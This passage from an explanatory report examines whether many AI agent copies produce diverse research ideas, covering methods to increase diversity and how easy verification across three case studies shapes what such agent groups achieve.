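The agents' overall lead in the Gemini ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Ratings for papers from the other 34 laboratories were not significantly different from those for the human preprints. The first laboratory may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests a good procedure can matter more than additional laboratories.

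### Whether copies have the same ideas

Low novelty is less of a problem if different copies have different ideas, because a large enough group will then try something unusual. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that copies often have the same ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), researchers asked models 300 times each to choose novel combinations from a list of research ingredients. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside a neural network, appeared in 43% of Claude's combinations and 26% of Gemini's. With a sampling method designed to find less obvious combinations, the most common ingredient appeared in only 7%.

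*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares models with people more directly, by giving each model the literature behind 11,683 human research ideas and asking it for its own ideas. Every model's mix of ideas differed greatly from the human mix, particularly in the kinds of opportunity the ideas pursued.

Stronger models may be less repetitive. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Models that answer without first reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored a wider range. Without prompting, no model proposed that an effect might not exist, which people do more readily.

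How much similarity costs depends on what the copies are for. If a firm averages their judgments, it can estimate how many independent opinions it is getting with a standard formula from statistics:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, sixteen copies are worth 1.9 independent opinions, and a million are worth 2. Experiments in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed a similar pattern. Two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones on benchmark questions, though the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights.

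Similarity among copies matters less in a search where a correct answer is easy to recognize. Suppose only one copy in 10,000 tries the approach that works. A group of 100 has a 1% chance of including such a copy, a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a group of 100,000 is almost certain to include one. Most of the group's work is wasted, but the firm still gets its answer. Without a good way to check the results, the firm would have trouble telling the correct answer from the others.

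The simplest way to get more varied ideas from copies is to give them different instructions. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, asked three models for 150 responses to each of 12 creative tasks. Telling a model to stand out from other responses to the same task made the responses more varied without making them worse, and used about 10% more tokens. Having the model first propose five broad directions, then dividing the responses equally among them, worked better. The tasks were short stories, slogans and new uses for everyday objects, so the benefit for research is uncertain.

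Giving copies different personas can also help. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary personas produced more varied ideas with GPT-4o than personas described as creative. Yang and colleagues had sixteen small agents vote on each answer and found that different personas raised the score from 89.7% to 92.1% on school mathematics and from 84.9% to 88.9% on science questions.

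Firms can also mix models from different developers. Yang and colleagues found that a mixture of three did better than the average of groups using only one. The society of 936 agents contained several kinds of model, but so many agents shared the same few that they had common blind spots. Giving agents separate roles doesn't fully solve this either. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a protein design team that assigned some agents to review the others' work. This helped, but the reviewers shared some of the other agents' assumptions.

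Trammell suggests that a hundred AI copies, each as intelligent as Einstein, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. He expects separate training to solve this problem eventually. However, separately trained copies would lose some of the advantage of starting with the same knowledge.

How groups share results also affects how varied their work remains. In controlled trials described by Maier, agents who could see one another's scores converged on an early leader. OpenAI let its Navier–Stokes groups work on different versions and approaches for some time before it pooled their insights, which may have kept them from converging too soon. There was no comparison group without this arrangement, so its effect is unknown.

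### Checking and public knowledge

The three main cases differ in how quickly somebody can check a result, and this seems to explain their success better than the number of agents does:

| | Navier–Stokes | Brain-cell data | Society of agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | About 10,000 at once | 1,946 | 936 |
| Time | 88 hours | 32 minutes | 12 weeks |
| How to check a result | Lean, after 17 hours of translation | Laboratory experiments on each lead | Running the code, but this doesn't show whether an idea is important |
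| Where the knowledge came from | Published mathematics | Published biology and an existing atlas | Published AI research and open-weight models |
| Outcome | A proof of a famous result | Leads that need testing | Careful measurements and few new ideas |

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the same difference between fields. In mathematics, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes almost no effort. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question, so an AI system has to learn from a small number of noisy, delayed results.

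Even in mathematics, checking leaves some work for people. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Torres reports a gap of this kind in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. A valid proof can also be impossible to follow. Nobody yet understands a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians have organized a project to extract a readable argument from it. This would be like a company having a working pump that none of its engineers can explain, which matters as soon as somebody wants to change the design.

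In all three cases, the agents could find nearly everything they needed to know about the subject in published papers, open data or files they had made themselves. Most of the private know-how belonged to the people running the agents. OpenAI's staff knew how to train the model and organize thousands of copies of it, and they stayed in charge throughout. These cases are therefore strong evidence that large groups of agents can solve hard problems in fields where most knowledge is public, but only weak evidence about whether they can replace an organization's own knowledge.

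The pump firm is closest to the brain-cell study, because its tests are slow, but many of the facts it needs were never public.
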